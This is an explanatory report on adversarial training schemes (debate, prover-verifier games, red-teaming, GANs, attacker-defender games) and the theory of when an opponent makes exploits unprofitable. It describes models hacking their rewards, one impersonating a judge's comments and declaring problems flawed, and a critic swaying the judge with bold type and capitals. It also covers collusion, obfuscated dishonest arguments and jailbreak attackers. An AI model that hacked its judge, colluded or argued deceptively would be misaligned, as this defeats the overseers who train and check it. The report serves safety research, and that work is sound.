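# Using competing AI systems to expose each other's exploits

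## How one AI system can be used to expose another's exploits

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system produces an answer, a scorer rates it, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A program can rate the answer to a sum or a chess problem, but no program can reliably rate a research plan or a summary of a long document, so developers may use another AI model to rate those. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The scoring model makes mistakes, and a system under training tends to find them. Several lines of research try to fix this by adding a competing AI system and rewarding it for exposing how the first one exploits the scorer's mistakes.

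*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a language model, Alice, on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice's reward came from a weaker model, the judge, which read each solution and voted on whether the final answer was right. The experimenters also had the correct answers, but used them only to measure what was happening. Alice learned to earn high rewards for wrong answers by inserting remarks that posed as the judge's own comments, writing in an authoritative tone and declaring problems flawed. The experimenters then added a critic, Bob, which read Alice's solution and wrote an objection before the judge voted. If Alice got a fraction r of the votes, it earned r and Bob earned 1 − r, so six votes out of eight gave Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. When trained against Bob, Alice no longer impersonated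 the judge, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The judge's vote is a *proxy*, a measurable score that stands in for what the trainers want, which here is a correct solution. Goodhart's law describes how proxies fail. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording of the law, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper distinguishes a weak law, under which pushing the measure further doesn't advance the goal, from a strong law, under which it harms the goal. It proves that which law holds depends on how the gap between measure and goal is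 distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not too rare.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort the ways that selecting on a proxy can fail. They imagine a regulator who cares about the true value G(s) of a state s but can measure only a proxy M(s), and so keeps the states where M passes some threshold. In the *regressional* form, M is G plus noise, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. In the *extremal* form, selection reaches states unlike any in which people had observed the link between M and G. In the *causal* form, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link, as when a teacher drills pupils in test-taking and two test scores that used to be correlated no longer are.

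In *adversarial Goodhart*, an agent with its own goals causes the failure. The agent may act on those goals knowing how the regulator will select, or the regulator may create the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after the (possibly legendary) bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. In their notation, the incentive changes the agent's goal from G_A to G_A + M_R, where M_R is the regulator's metric, and the agent then looks for causes of M_R that the regulator had overlooked. Reinforcement learning before a judge fits this pattern closely, because training rewards Alice for votes and text made to look like the judge's is an overlooked cause of votes.

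Four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) described adversarial Goodhart as something the models of the day were too weak to carry out. It warned that more capable models might one day manage it, and that the regularities measured in the paper could then break down.

In reinforcement learning, the problem is usually called *reward hacking*. A system learns to raise its reward through *exploits*, outputs that score well with the judge without being good, so reward rises while real quality stalls or falls. Kenton and colleagues track this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. If the two agree less and less during training, the system is hacking its reward. An update rule that strengthens whatever scored well is enough to cause this, even if the system doesn't intend to deceive.

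In a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton conjecture that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws in it unless something in the training process prevents this. If they are right, using a better judge would only delay the exploits, whereas an opponent that keeps learning has a chance of keeping up with the system being trained.

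### Four designs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for questions that a human cannot judge unaided. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better because it is warmer, but Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only one line of attack and reply, and relies on each side to have chosen its best. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Alice and Bob in the mathematics experiment play a lopsided version of this game, in which Alice answers and Bob only objects.

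Unlike debate, the method in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the judge as well. The judge, called the *verifier*, earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A more powerful *prover* earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the correct answer is no. In one task, the question is whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover learns to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learns to look there. If the image has no plus, the prover sends the coordinates of the most convincing patch it can find, and the verifier looks there and answers no.

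A *red-team model* writes questions meant to make another model fail. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), one language model wrote questions for a chatbot, the target, and a classifier judged whether each reply was offensive. In the version that used reinforcement learning, the question-writing model received a higher reward the more offensive the classifier rated the reply. A penalty for straying far from its original way of writing kept it from repeating a single successful question. The target does not learn during this process. Developers collect its failures and use them to repair it, for instance by removing examples from its training data.

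The oldest design comes from image generation. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set a *generator*, which turns random noise into samples such as pictures of digits, against a *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. They compare the two to counterfeiters and police. Both play for one quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

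Here x is a real sample, z is noise, G(z) is the fake that the generator makes from it, D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that its input is real, and E is an average. The discriminator raises V by rating real samples high and fakes low, while the generator lowers V by making fakes that the discriminator rates high. Given unlimited capacity, training ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the real data and the discriminator outputs one half for every input.

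| Design | Players | What earns each a reward | Who judges | What developers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters, or a solver and a critic | A verdict in the player's own favour | A human, or a model usually weaker than the debaters | The answer from before the debate began |
| Prover–verifier game | Prover and verifier | Prover: a "yes", true or false. Verifier: the right answer | The verifier, itself in training | The verifier, which can now take messages from a prover it does not trust |
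| Red-team model | Red-team model and target | Red-team model: harmful replies. Target: nothing during the game | A classifier | The target, after repair |
| Generator–discriminator training | Generator and discriminator | Generator: fakes that pass. Discriminator: telling real from fake | The discriminator, itself in training | The generator |

The designs differ most in their access to ground truth. A trainer always knows which samples are real, so training can correct the discriminator every time it errs. Anil and colleagues likewise correct their verifier with known answers. The classifier in red-teaming learned from examples beforehand and can be wrong about a new reply. Debate is for cases in which nobody has the answer, so the judge's errors go directly into the rewards. Success with image generators is therefore weak evidence that debate will work with a fallible judge.

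### Zero-sum games, self-play and equilibrium

A game is *zero-sum* when the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks treats this as the simplest form of the generator–discriminator contest. Alice's r and Bob's 1 − r add up to one instead of zero, but this doesn't change how either should play. Irving and colleagues want pure conflict because nobody has an independent test of honesty. If both debaters were rewarded when both are honest, they could agree on a consistent pair of lies. Prover–verifier games are not zero-sum, because both players benefit from a yes when the right answer is yes.

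In *self-play*, the opposing players, often copies of one model, improve by competing against each other. Programs for Go and chess became superhuman this way. According to Irving and colleagues, self-play has two advantages for debate. Each player always faces an opponent of about its own level, so the task gets harder as the player improves. Neither player also becomes strong enough to tell lies the other can't refute. In the DeepMind experiment, a single set of weights plays both Alice and Bob, with different instructions for each. The drawback is that the model may miss the same things in both roles.

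To predict where such training might end up, researchers borrow solution concepts from game theory.

- In a *Nash equilibrium* no player gains by departing alone. Example: the verifier ignores the prover, the prover sends gibberish, and neither can do better by changing on its own.
- In a *Stackelberg equilibrium* one player commits first, knowing that the other will respond as well as it can. Example: the verifier commits to answering yes only if it finds a plus at the coordinates it receives, which leaves the prover nothing better to send than true coordinates.
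- A *dominant strategy* is best whatever the other player does. Example: a verifier that already knows the answer to the one problem before it should output that answer, no matter what the prover sends.

A dominant strategy gives a developer a much stronger guarantee than a Nash equilibrium. If honesty were a dominant strategy in debate, it would be the best choice against any opponent, including a badly trained one. If honesty is only part of a Nash equilibrium, it is guaranteed to be the best choice only against an opponent who is also playing that equilibrium, and the same game may have other equilibria that are useless. Anil and colleagues show that the outcome also depends heavily on the order of moves. When the verifier commits to its rule before seeing the problem and before the prover chooses a strategy, every equilibrium is a working method of proof. When the prover commits first,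 its best strategy is to send no information, because the verifier will use any information against it.

Training may also fail to reach the equilibrium. The result that the generator–discriminator game ends there assumes unrestricted players. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that with neural networks, the game loses the convexity properties that classical convergence results require. Irving and colleagues worry that debate training could cycle. Both agents would learn to be honest and, without practice, forget how to catch lies. Whichever agent started lying again would then win for a while.

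### What the opponent has to achieve

A good contest between Alice and Bob would have two properties from the theory of proofs, completeness and soundness. A verifier is *complete* if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and *sound* if no prover can convince it of a false one. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. In Alice and Bob's contest, completeness means that a correct solution can survive Bob's objections, and soundness means that Bob can expose a wrong one.

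All four designs rely on changing which behaviour training rewards. A system in training learns an exploit because the exploit wins. If an opponent can make the exploit lose, training stops favouring it, and the pressure that used to push the system to exploit the judge's weaknesses starts pushing it to give better answers. This works only as long as the opponent gets more reward for exposing real exploits than for anything else it could do, and there are two reasons to doubt that it will.

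The opponent may miss an exploit or choose not to report it, and in either case the wrong answer stands and soundness fails. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that biases from training data limit both the red-team model, which may never ask the question that reveals a fault, and the classifier, which may pass a faulty reply. Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that two misaligned systems could collude to fool the judge. They propose starting with models that are not yet misaligned enough to collude, and training them so that neither gains by starting to.

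The other doubt is that the opponent may mislead the judge. *Judge hacking* means winning a verdict by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of on the merits, and a critic can do it as easily as a solver. Bob, the critic, used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw. In early runs without a limit on the length of its critiques, Bob won almost every time. Correct solutions then lose, so completeness fails and Alice has little reason to be right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can tolerate some of this, because developers discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They would accept even a lying Bob if it made Alice more careful. Their remedy is to cap the length of the critique, but they acknowledge that a critic with a hundred words may not have room to explain a subtle error, which the judge will then miss.

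## Theory of adding an opponent: when it changes what pays

An opponent can fail by missing exploits or by persuading the judge to reject sound answers. The simple algebraic model below puts both failures on the same scale. It was made for this report as an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Suppose a system in training can submit either a sound answer or an exploit. The judge alone accepts a sound answer with probability h and an exploit with probability e. An opponent then argues for rejection. It overturns an accepted exploit with probability q and an accepted sound answer with probability s. Acceptance earns 1 and rejection earns 0, so a sound answer earns h(1 − s) on average and an exploit earns e(1 − q). Soundness pays when

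h(1 − s) > e(1 − q)

Let h = 0.6 and e = 0.7, so that exploits convince this judge slightly more often than sound answers do.

| Opponent | q | s | Sound answer earns | Exploit earns | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | The exploit |
| Catches half the exploits and rarely misleads | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.35 | Soundness |
| Shares the judge's blind spot | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.63 | The exploit |
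| Wins regardless of merit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.35 | The exploit |
| Defeats nearly everything, exploits most of all | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.035 | Soundness |

Whether the opponent makes soundness the better strategy depends on how much more often sound answers survive it than exploits do, not on how often it wins overall. A critic that overturns half of everything halves both payoffs and leaves the exploit ahead. Only 12% of sound answers survive the critic in the last row, yet the payoff for soundness is more than three times the payoff for exploiting. A developer who discards the critic after training might accept that low survival rate, but one who kept it as a filter would throw away most of the good answers. The gap between the two payoffs is also only 0.085, compared with 0.19 in the second row, which gives a noisy training run a weaker signal.

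The opponent doesn't have to be very good. If it wrongly overturns one sound answer in ten, it needs to catch only about 23% of exploits. With a worse judge that accepts 90% of exploits, the opponent would need to catch just over 40%.

The model makes two generous assumptions: that the system can always produce a sound answer if it tries, and that there is only one exploit. If the system could solve only half the problems, and its honest failures earned nothing, trying honestly would earn 0.27 against the second opponent, while the exploit would still earn 0.35. If there were ten exploits, and the opponent caught nine of them 90% of the time and the tenth 10% of the time, its average catch rate would be 82%. But the tenth exploit would earn 0.63, and training would tend to find it. So q has to be high even for the exploit the opponent catches least often.

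In real training q and s also change as the players learn. The theory of such games is mostly about where they end up.

### Generators and discriminators

Image generation offers a case in which, on paper, the opponent removes every exploit. Goodfellow and colleagues start by fixing the generator and working out the best possible discriminator. If the real data produce a sample x with density p_data(x) and the generator produces it with density p_g(x), the discriminator does best by outputting

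D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

This is the probability that x is real, given that real samples and fakes are equally common. Putting D* back into the game's value gives the quantity that the generator tries to lower:

C(G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is never negative and equals zero only when they are identical. The generator can therefore reach its minimum only by matching the data distribution exactly. If it makes some kind of image more often than that kind appears in the real data, D* falls for those images.

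Goodfellow and colleagues also prove that training makes the generator's distribution, p_g, converge to the data distribution under strong assumptions: both players have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator, and each step adjusts p_g directly. Real training adjusts network weights instead, and in their experiments they updated the discriminator only once per generator update. They warn that if the generator trains too long without enough updates to the discriminator, it may collapse, turning many different noise inputs into the same output.

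An opponent that is too far ahead also causes trouble. Early in training, the discriminator can reject fakes so confidently that small improvements hardly change the generator's score. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this by training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)) instead of minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))). This keeps the game's fixed point the same but gives the generator a much stronger training signal when it is losing.

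Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, drop the assumption of unlimited capacity and consider discriminators with p parameters. They find that with roughly p/ε² samples from a distribution, ignoring constants and logarithms, no discriminator of that size can separate the samples from the full distribution by more than ε. This is because there are only so many meaningfully different networks with p parameters, and on a large enough set of samples every one of them has nearly the same average output as on the full distribution. Giving the discriminator more training examples doesn't help, because the limit comes from its size.

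With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, the list would contain roughly 100 million samples. That may still be too few to cover every kind of picture in a data set, because the number of kinds may grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. A generator that had memorized such a list would do badly on Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure in Goodfellow and colleagues' proof. Arora and colleagues calculate that the divergence between a Gaussian distribution and a finite sample from it is log 2, the largest possible value.

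They then show that this can be a stable outcome. A mixture of about p/ε² generators, again leaving out constants and logarithms, and a discriminator that outputs one half for every input form an approximate equilibrium, where neither side can gain more than a small amount by changing. In the proof, each generator in the mixture may just repeat a single sample. The discriminator also outputs one half for every input when the ideal game succeeds, so a developer who saw only the game's score couldn't tell a generator that had learned the data from one that covered little of it. According to Arora and colleagues, follow-up experiments confirmed that trained generators lack diversity.

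Each picture from such a generator may look good. The fault is that some kinds of picture are missing, which is hard for an opponent to notice when it inspects outputs one at a time.

### Attackers and defenders

Researchers have since built similar games around harmful requests, in which an attacker writes prompts, a defender answers them, and both learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) includes the same attack-success score in both players' rewards, but with opposite signs, much as the generator and discriminator push one quantity in opposite directions.

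*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a safety guarantee for a game in which an attacker writes prompts and a defender replies. A reward model scores each pair of prompt and reply between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1, a safe one scores 0 or more, and a bare refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker tries to lower it. The guarantee is that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every possible prompt is safe, including prompts the attacker never sends.

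The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some prompt still draws an unsafe reply from the defender at equilibrium.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time and hold the defender's average score at −1.
3. The attacker at equilibrium does at least as well as any alternative attacker, so the defender must already be averaging −1.
4. The defender could refuse everything and average at least 0. It would gain by changing, so this was not an equilibrium.

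The guarantee covers prompts the attacker never sent, because the attacker would switch to any prompt that succeeded. It also depends on the system being able to refuse safely. A system that solves mathematics problems has no such safe option, because declining to answer is not a correct solution.

A model that refused every request would satisfy the theorem, so Liu and colleagues add harmless prompts to the training and penalize the defender for refusing them. This complicates the proof a little, because refusing a harmless prompt now earns the reward for a safe reply minus the penalty, and that total stays at 0 or above only if the penalty is no larger than the reward.

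Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only on average. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Suppose a defender answers a prompt with an unsafe reply worth −1 one time in ten and otherwise with a safe reply worth 0.5. Its average is 0.35, which meets the condition. If the attacker sent that prompt, the defender could do better by dropping the unsafe reply, but a Nash equilibrium requires the defender to do its best only on the prompts it actually receives.

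Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter concept, the *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which the defender's behaviour must be optimal for every prompt, whether or not the attacker sends it. They assume that every prompt has a safe fallback worth at least 0, so the best reply to any prompt is also worth at least 0. A defender that sometimes gave a reply worse than the best one could raise its average by never giving it. Every reply an optimal defender might produce is therefore as good as the best one, and so is safe.

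This proof doesn't rely on the attacker. Wen and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion than Liu and colleagues because they make a stronger assumption, that the defender already responds optimally to every prompt. The hard part is then producing such a defender. In practice, the attacker is needed to find prompts that the defender still handles badly, and the game gives the defender no direct incentive to improve on prompts the attacker doesn't try.

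### Where the guarantee stops applying

Liu and colleagues' proof assumes an attacker that can find any prompt that works, but trained attackers search much more narrowly. When the team trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic, according to a language model that sorted the attacks into 35 types. When the defender was learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks. By the team's measure, the effective number of tactics rose from 1.9 to 4.6, a clear improvement but still a small fraction of the 35 types.

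Developers also restrict the search on purpose. Liu and colleagues reward the attacker for following a set format and preserving the intent of the original request. They treat these rules as limits on which attackers may play, so the theorem covers only attackers that obey them, which real attackers have no reason to do. The game also consists of only one prompt and one reply. X-Teaming, a separate system that attacks over several turns, still succeeded 62 to 80% of the time against their three trained Qwen models.

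A second gap comes from the reward model, because both theorems count a reply as safe if the reward model scores it 0 or more. If a harmful reply scores that high, the defender can keep producing it at equilibrium, and the attacker gains nothing by eliciting it. A better attacker wouldn't help, because it learns from the same mistaken scores. Liu and colleagues checked their trained models with judges not used in training and still found them safer. This makes it unlikely that the gains came from one judge's quirks, but it doesn't rule out errors that all the judges share.

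The attacker may also be rewarded for the wrong thing. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker shouldn't simply earn whatever the defender loses. Under that rule, it can win by getting the defender to write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer to a request nor a good refusal of a harmful one. They expect such training to approximate the equilibrium poorly and leave the defender fragile. In their version, the attacker earns reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so it has to disguise one kind of request as the other. This is meant to fix the problem in the fourth row of the table, where the opponent wins without exposing anything.

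Both theorems describe an equilibrium, but neither shows that training will reach it. Wen and colleagues think large language models cannot reach an exact equilibrium, so they approximate one by training the defender and the attacker in turn, freezing each while the other improves.

### The advantage of moving last

In such a scheme, the player that is learning has the *last-mover advantage* because its opponent is fixed. The defender can learn the habits of a frozen attacker, and the attacker can search for whatever still works on a frozen defender. This advantage also matters after training, because the developer releases a defender that has stopped learning, and outsiders can then attack it. The defender may have beaten the last attacker in training by learning that attacker's habits.

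At an exact equilibrium, no player could gain by adapting further, so it wouldn't matter who moved last. In some other games, the order of moves doesn't affect the value, but *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the usual conditions for this fail with neural networks. In image generation, if the discriminator adapts last, it catches a generator that keeps repeating one picture, so the generator has to match the data. If the generator adapts last, it can produce only the picture that the current discriminator rates highest, which is the collapse that Goodfellow and colleagues warn about.

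Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the prover–verifier game, which differ in who commits first and in when the players see the problem. A working method of proof is an equilibrium in three of them. Of these three, only the version in which the players choose simultaneously also has useless equilibria; in the other two, the verifier commits first.

When the verifier commits to a rule first, the prover can search for a message that fools it. This threat improves the result because it gives the verifier a reason to abandon any rule that can be fooled or that rejects true claims. The verifier would score better with a complete and sound rule, since the prover's best response to such a rule is to send correct proofs. This argument fails if the two choose at the same time. A verifier that switches to a better rule then can't count on the prover to start sending proofs, and the pair may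 stay stuck with a verifier that ignores all messages. Anil and colleagues call this the *coordination problem*.

The result assumes that the verifier can implement some complete and sound rule. If the verifier is too limited, like Arora and colleagues' discriminators, there may be no such rule.

Later papers extend the theorem to more complex settings. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves it for a verifier that scores solutions from both a helpful prover and a "sneaky" one. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) allows for a solver whose answer may be wrong, with separate models translating its solution for the verifier. Debate can require a different player to commit first. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), that player is the debater Alice, because the proof can construct a suitable opponent,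 Bob, only once her strategy is fixed.

Developers should therefore choose the rule they will rely on by assuming that the opponent has fully adapted to it, and test it against such an opponent. Anil and colleagues ran such a test by freezing their verifier and optimizing messages directly to convince it, and the verifier held up.

A fixed judge, such as the one in Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment, gets none of this benefit. It commits first, but nobody chose its rule by working out how Alice would respond, so Alice gets the advantage of moving last. Adding Bob lets the critic move last within each exchange, which can raise both q and s in the inequality.

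### Cycling

Two players that keep adapting to each other may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, every fixed choice loses to some other choice, so players who always switch to what beats the opponent's current move cycle forever. Arora and colleagues show that simple generator–discriminator games can have the same structure, with no equilibrium in fixed strategies.

The illustrative model from the start of this section can cycle too. With h = 0.6, e = 0.7 and s = 0.1 as before, suppose there are two exploits, A and B, and the opponent can watch for only one at a time. It catches the one it is watching for 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. While it watches for A, exploit B earns 0.63 and a sound answer earns 0.54, so the system learns B. The opponent then learns to watch for B, and A becomes the best choice again. A sound answer is never the best choice, even though the opponent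 keeps learning to catch whatever the system did last. If the opponent instead chose at random which exploit to watch for, it would catch each one half the time, and both would earn 0.35, less than a sound answer.

The standard remedy in game theory is to randomize. An equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where players choose at random among fixed strategies, exists under much weaker conditions. Arora and colleagues tried a small version of this, training up to five generators and five discriminators together. On a standard set of small photographs, their mixture scored 7.72 on an automatic measure of image quality. The best comparable single generator scored 7.16, and one with five times as many parameters scored 7.34, so mixing helped a little more than size alone. Real photographs score 11.24.

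*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies players with low *regret*, the extra reward a player could have earned by sticking to the single best action throughout. If both players keep their regret low, the record of their moves over time approaches a kind of equilibrium, in which neither would have done better by committing to one action in advance. The players may still be changing from round to round, so a training run can come close to equilibrium as a whole while its final model, usually the one developers keep, is just one point on a cycle.

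Low regret is hard to achieve in games played with language, where the number of possible moves, N, is enormous. Chen and colleagues explain that no efficient method can guarantee it by always choosing the exact best response to the past. A method that adds random noise to each move's value before choosing the best one can guarantee it, with regret that grows only as √(T ln N) over T rounds. If the players chose among 2^100 possible messages for 10,000 rounds, regret would be about 0.08 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring a constant factor. The guarantee requires finding the best move after the noise is added, which a language model can at best approximate.

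Paulus and colleagues generate their training games with a running average of each player's past weights instead of its latest weights, and report that this makes training more stable. The regret results don't apply directly to this method, because averaging weights is different from choosing at random among old players.

Training can converge in some games. Anil and colleagues analyse one small enough to solve, in which the prover sees a single bit and is rewarded when the verifier answers 1, whatever the bit is. The prover can send only the true bit or a blank message. Gradient-based training reaches an equilibrium when the players move simultaneously. When the verifier moves first, Anil and colleagues prove only that training converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium.

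At larger scale, the evidence comes from developers watching their own training runs. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training an attacker against a varied group of defenders and calls the process "healthy and stable". Smooth curves for the current attacker against the current defenders would not show whether the defenders had forgotten how to stop earlier attacks. The paper also reports that the defenders became more robust on held-out tests, which is better evidence, at least for the kinds of attack in those tests.

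## Proofs about debate before a judge of limited ability

A debate judge can't settle the question being debated alone, unlike the reward model in the attacker–defender games, which can score a reply by itself. Theorists have therefore asked how hard a question a weak judge can answer correctly by watching two stronger players argue. They measure difficulty using computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

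### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Irving and colleagues put a program, H, in the place of the human judge. H runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, such a program can answer the questions in the class P. If one AI system hands it a solution to check, it can also answer those in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. A second system takes it further. If Alice makes a statement x about a question q and Bob replies with y, Alice can force a win exactly when

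∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

In words, she needs a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. Irving and colleagues prove that with a polynomial number of turns and a suitable H, optimal play gives the right answer to any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. One problem in PSPACE is playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns.

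Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how the judge manages this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. She has to give a count for each half of the range, and the two must add up to 32, so at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits that half in two, and they continue:

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Alice's claim |
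|---|---|---|
| 0 to 127 | 31 | 32 |
| 64 to 127 | 13 | 14 |
| 96 to 127 | 7 | 8 |
| 96 to 111 | 5 | 6 |
| 96 to 103 | 3 | 4 |
| 96 to 99 | 1 | 2 |
| 98 to 99 | 0 | 1 |
| 99 | 0 | 1 |

After seven rounds, Alice is committed to the claim that 99 is prime, which the judge can refute by dividing 99 by 3. If the numbers were up to 100 bits long, the range would contain about 10^30 of them, but the debate would take only 100 rounds. The judge does some addition and tests a single number.

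The judge doesn't have to read the whole debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits of the debate a judge must inspect. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates.

Bob's job is much harder because he has to know the true counts to tell which half is wrong. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10^15 steps at 100 bits. Other PSPACE problems are even harder. The theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" because they don't expect any real system to solve all of PSPACE.

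Debate needs a second debater when the computation depends on human judgement. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of any true PSPACE statement, and can't convince it of a false one except with small probability. But the checker needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that human judgement is a black box, which we can question but not inspect, and that the theorem is false once computations depend on a black box. Making two provers compete avoids this problem.

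### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with the method showed that it matters whether debaters have unlimited ability. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people in front of human judges. They found ways to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters used, such as evasiveness and shifting definitions, but they couldn't stop one. A dishonest debater could often build an *obfuscated argument*, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can find with a feasible amount of work, even if both know that the conclusion is wrong.

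They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two primes. Slightly tidied, the example runs as follows. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, because a reliable primality test shows that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says that it has none. If it had any, one of them would be no larger than its square root, so she picks some X in that range and makes two claims:

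1. No factor lies below X.
2. No factor lies between X and the square root.

One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without starting to factor the number, which no known computer can do. Splitting the claims further doesn't help, because she would have to guess each time which half contains the false one. The dishonest debater can make the same objection to the proof behind the primality test, saying that it contains a mistake she can't locate.

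Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring, so somebody would have found any mistake in the proof. They worry more about ordinary subjects. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could use the same tactic on every physics question they had been studying. In their recipe, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that an honest debater might make, and that is probably true if the dishonest debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues for the sub-claim, then repeats the process with another. If the answer is wrong, after twenty steps the debater has almost certainly collected some false premises without knowing which, and can use them to support nearly anything.

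Honest arguments on the same questions were also long. One tree of sub-questions had around 30 nodes when less than half of it was filled in, and judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single node to favour the honest side. Whether the long argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater present it and the other say that it probably has a flaw somewhere. If the judge sides with long arguments, liars win and soundness fails, but if the judge sides with the doubters, true but complicated conclusions lose and completeness fails.

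Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA, meaning those with a proof short enough for a polynomial-time algorithm to check, perhaps using randomness. This limit matters because experts are often right for reasons they can't write out. For example, a physicist can be justifiably 90% sure of an answer but unable to give a layperson an argument that supports 90% confidence at every step.

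### Doubly-efficient debate

A debater can hide a flaw in an argument that nobody has spelled out, and the simplest way to prevent this is to make her write out every step. In the 2024 protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, Alice writes down the entire computation behind her answer. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the answer is false, the text must contain a wrong step, and Bob can find it by redoing the computation.

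For a computation of T steps, each debater needs time proportional to about T log T, little more than it takes to solve the problem. The number of human judgements stays constant however large T is. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can work quickly. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

People disagree, so the paper also treats human judgement as a probability. Suppose a researcher wants a review of whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study for a clear methodological flaw and states that 3/4 of people would agree that it has one. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

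Small errors in these probabilities can add up, so the theorem requires that if no human answer's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than K·δ, for some constant K. The average of many yes-or-no answers easily meets this condition, but a test of whether the number of yeses is odd does not, because changing a single answer flips the result. The number of human judgements grows as K², so the method saves effort only if K is well below √T. Even a constant number of judgements can be large. With the values in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one objection takes about 20 million samples of human judgement. A practical version would presumably accept looser guarantees.

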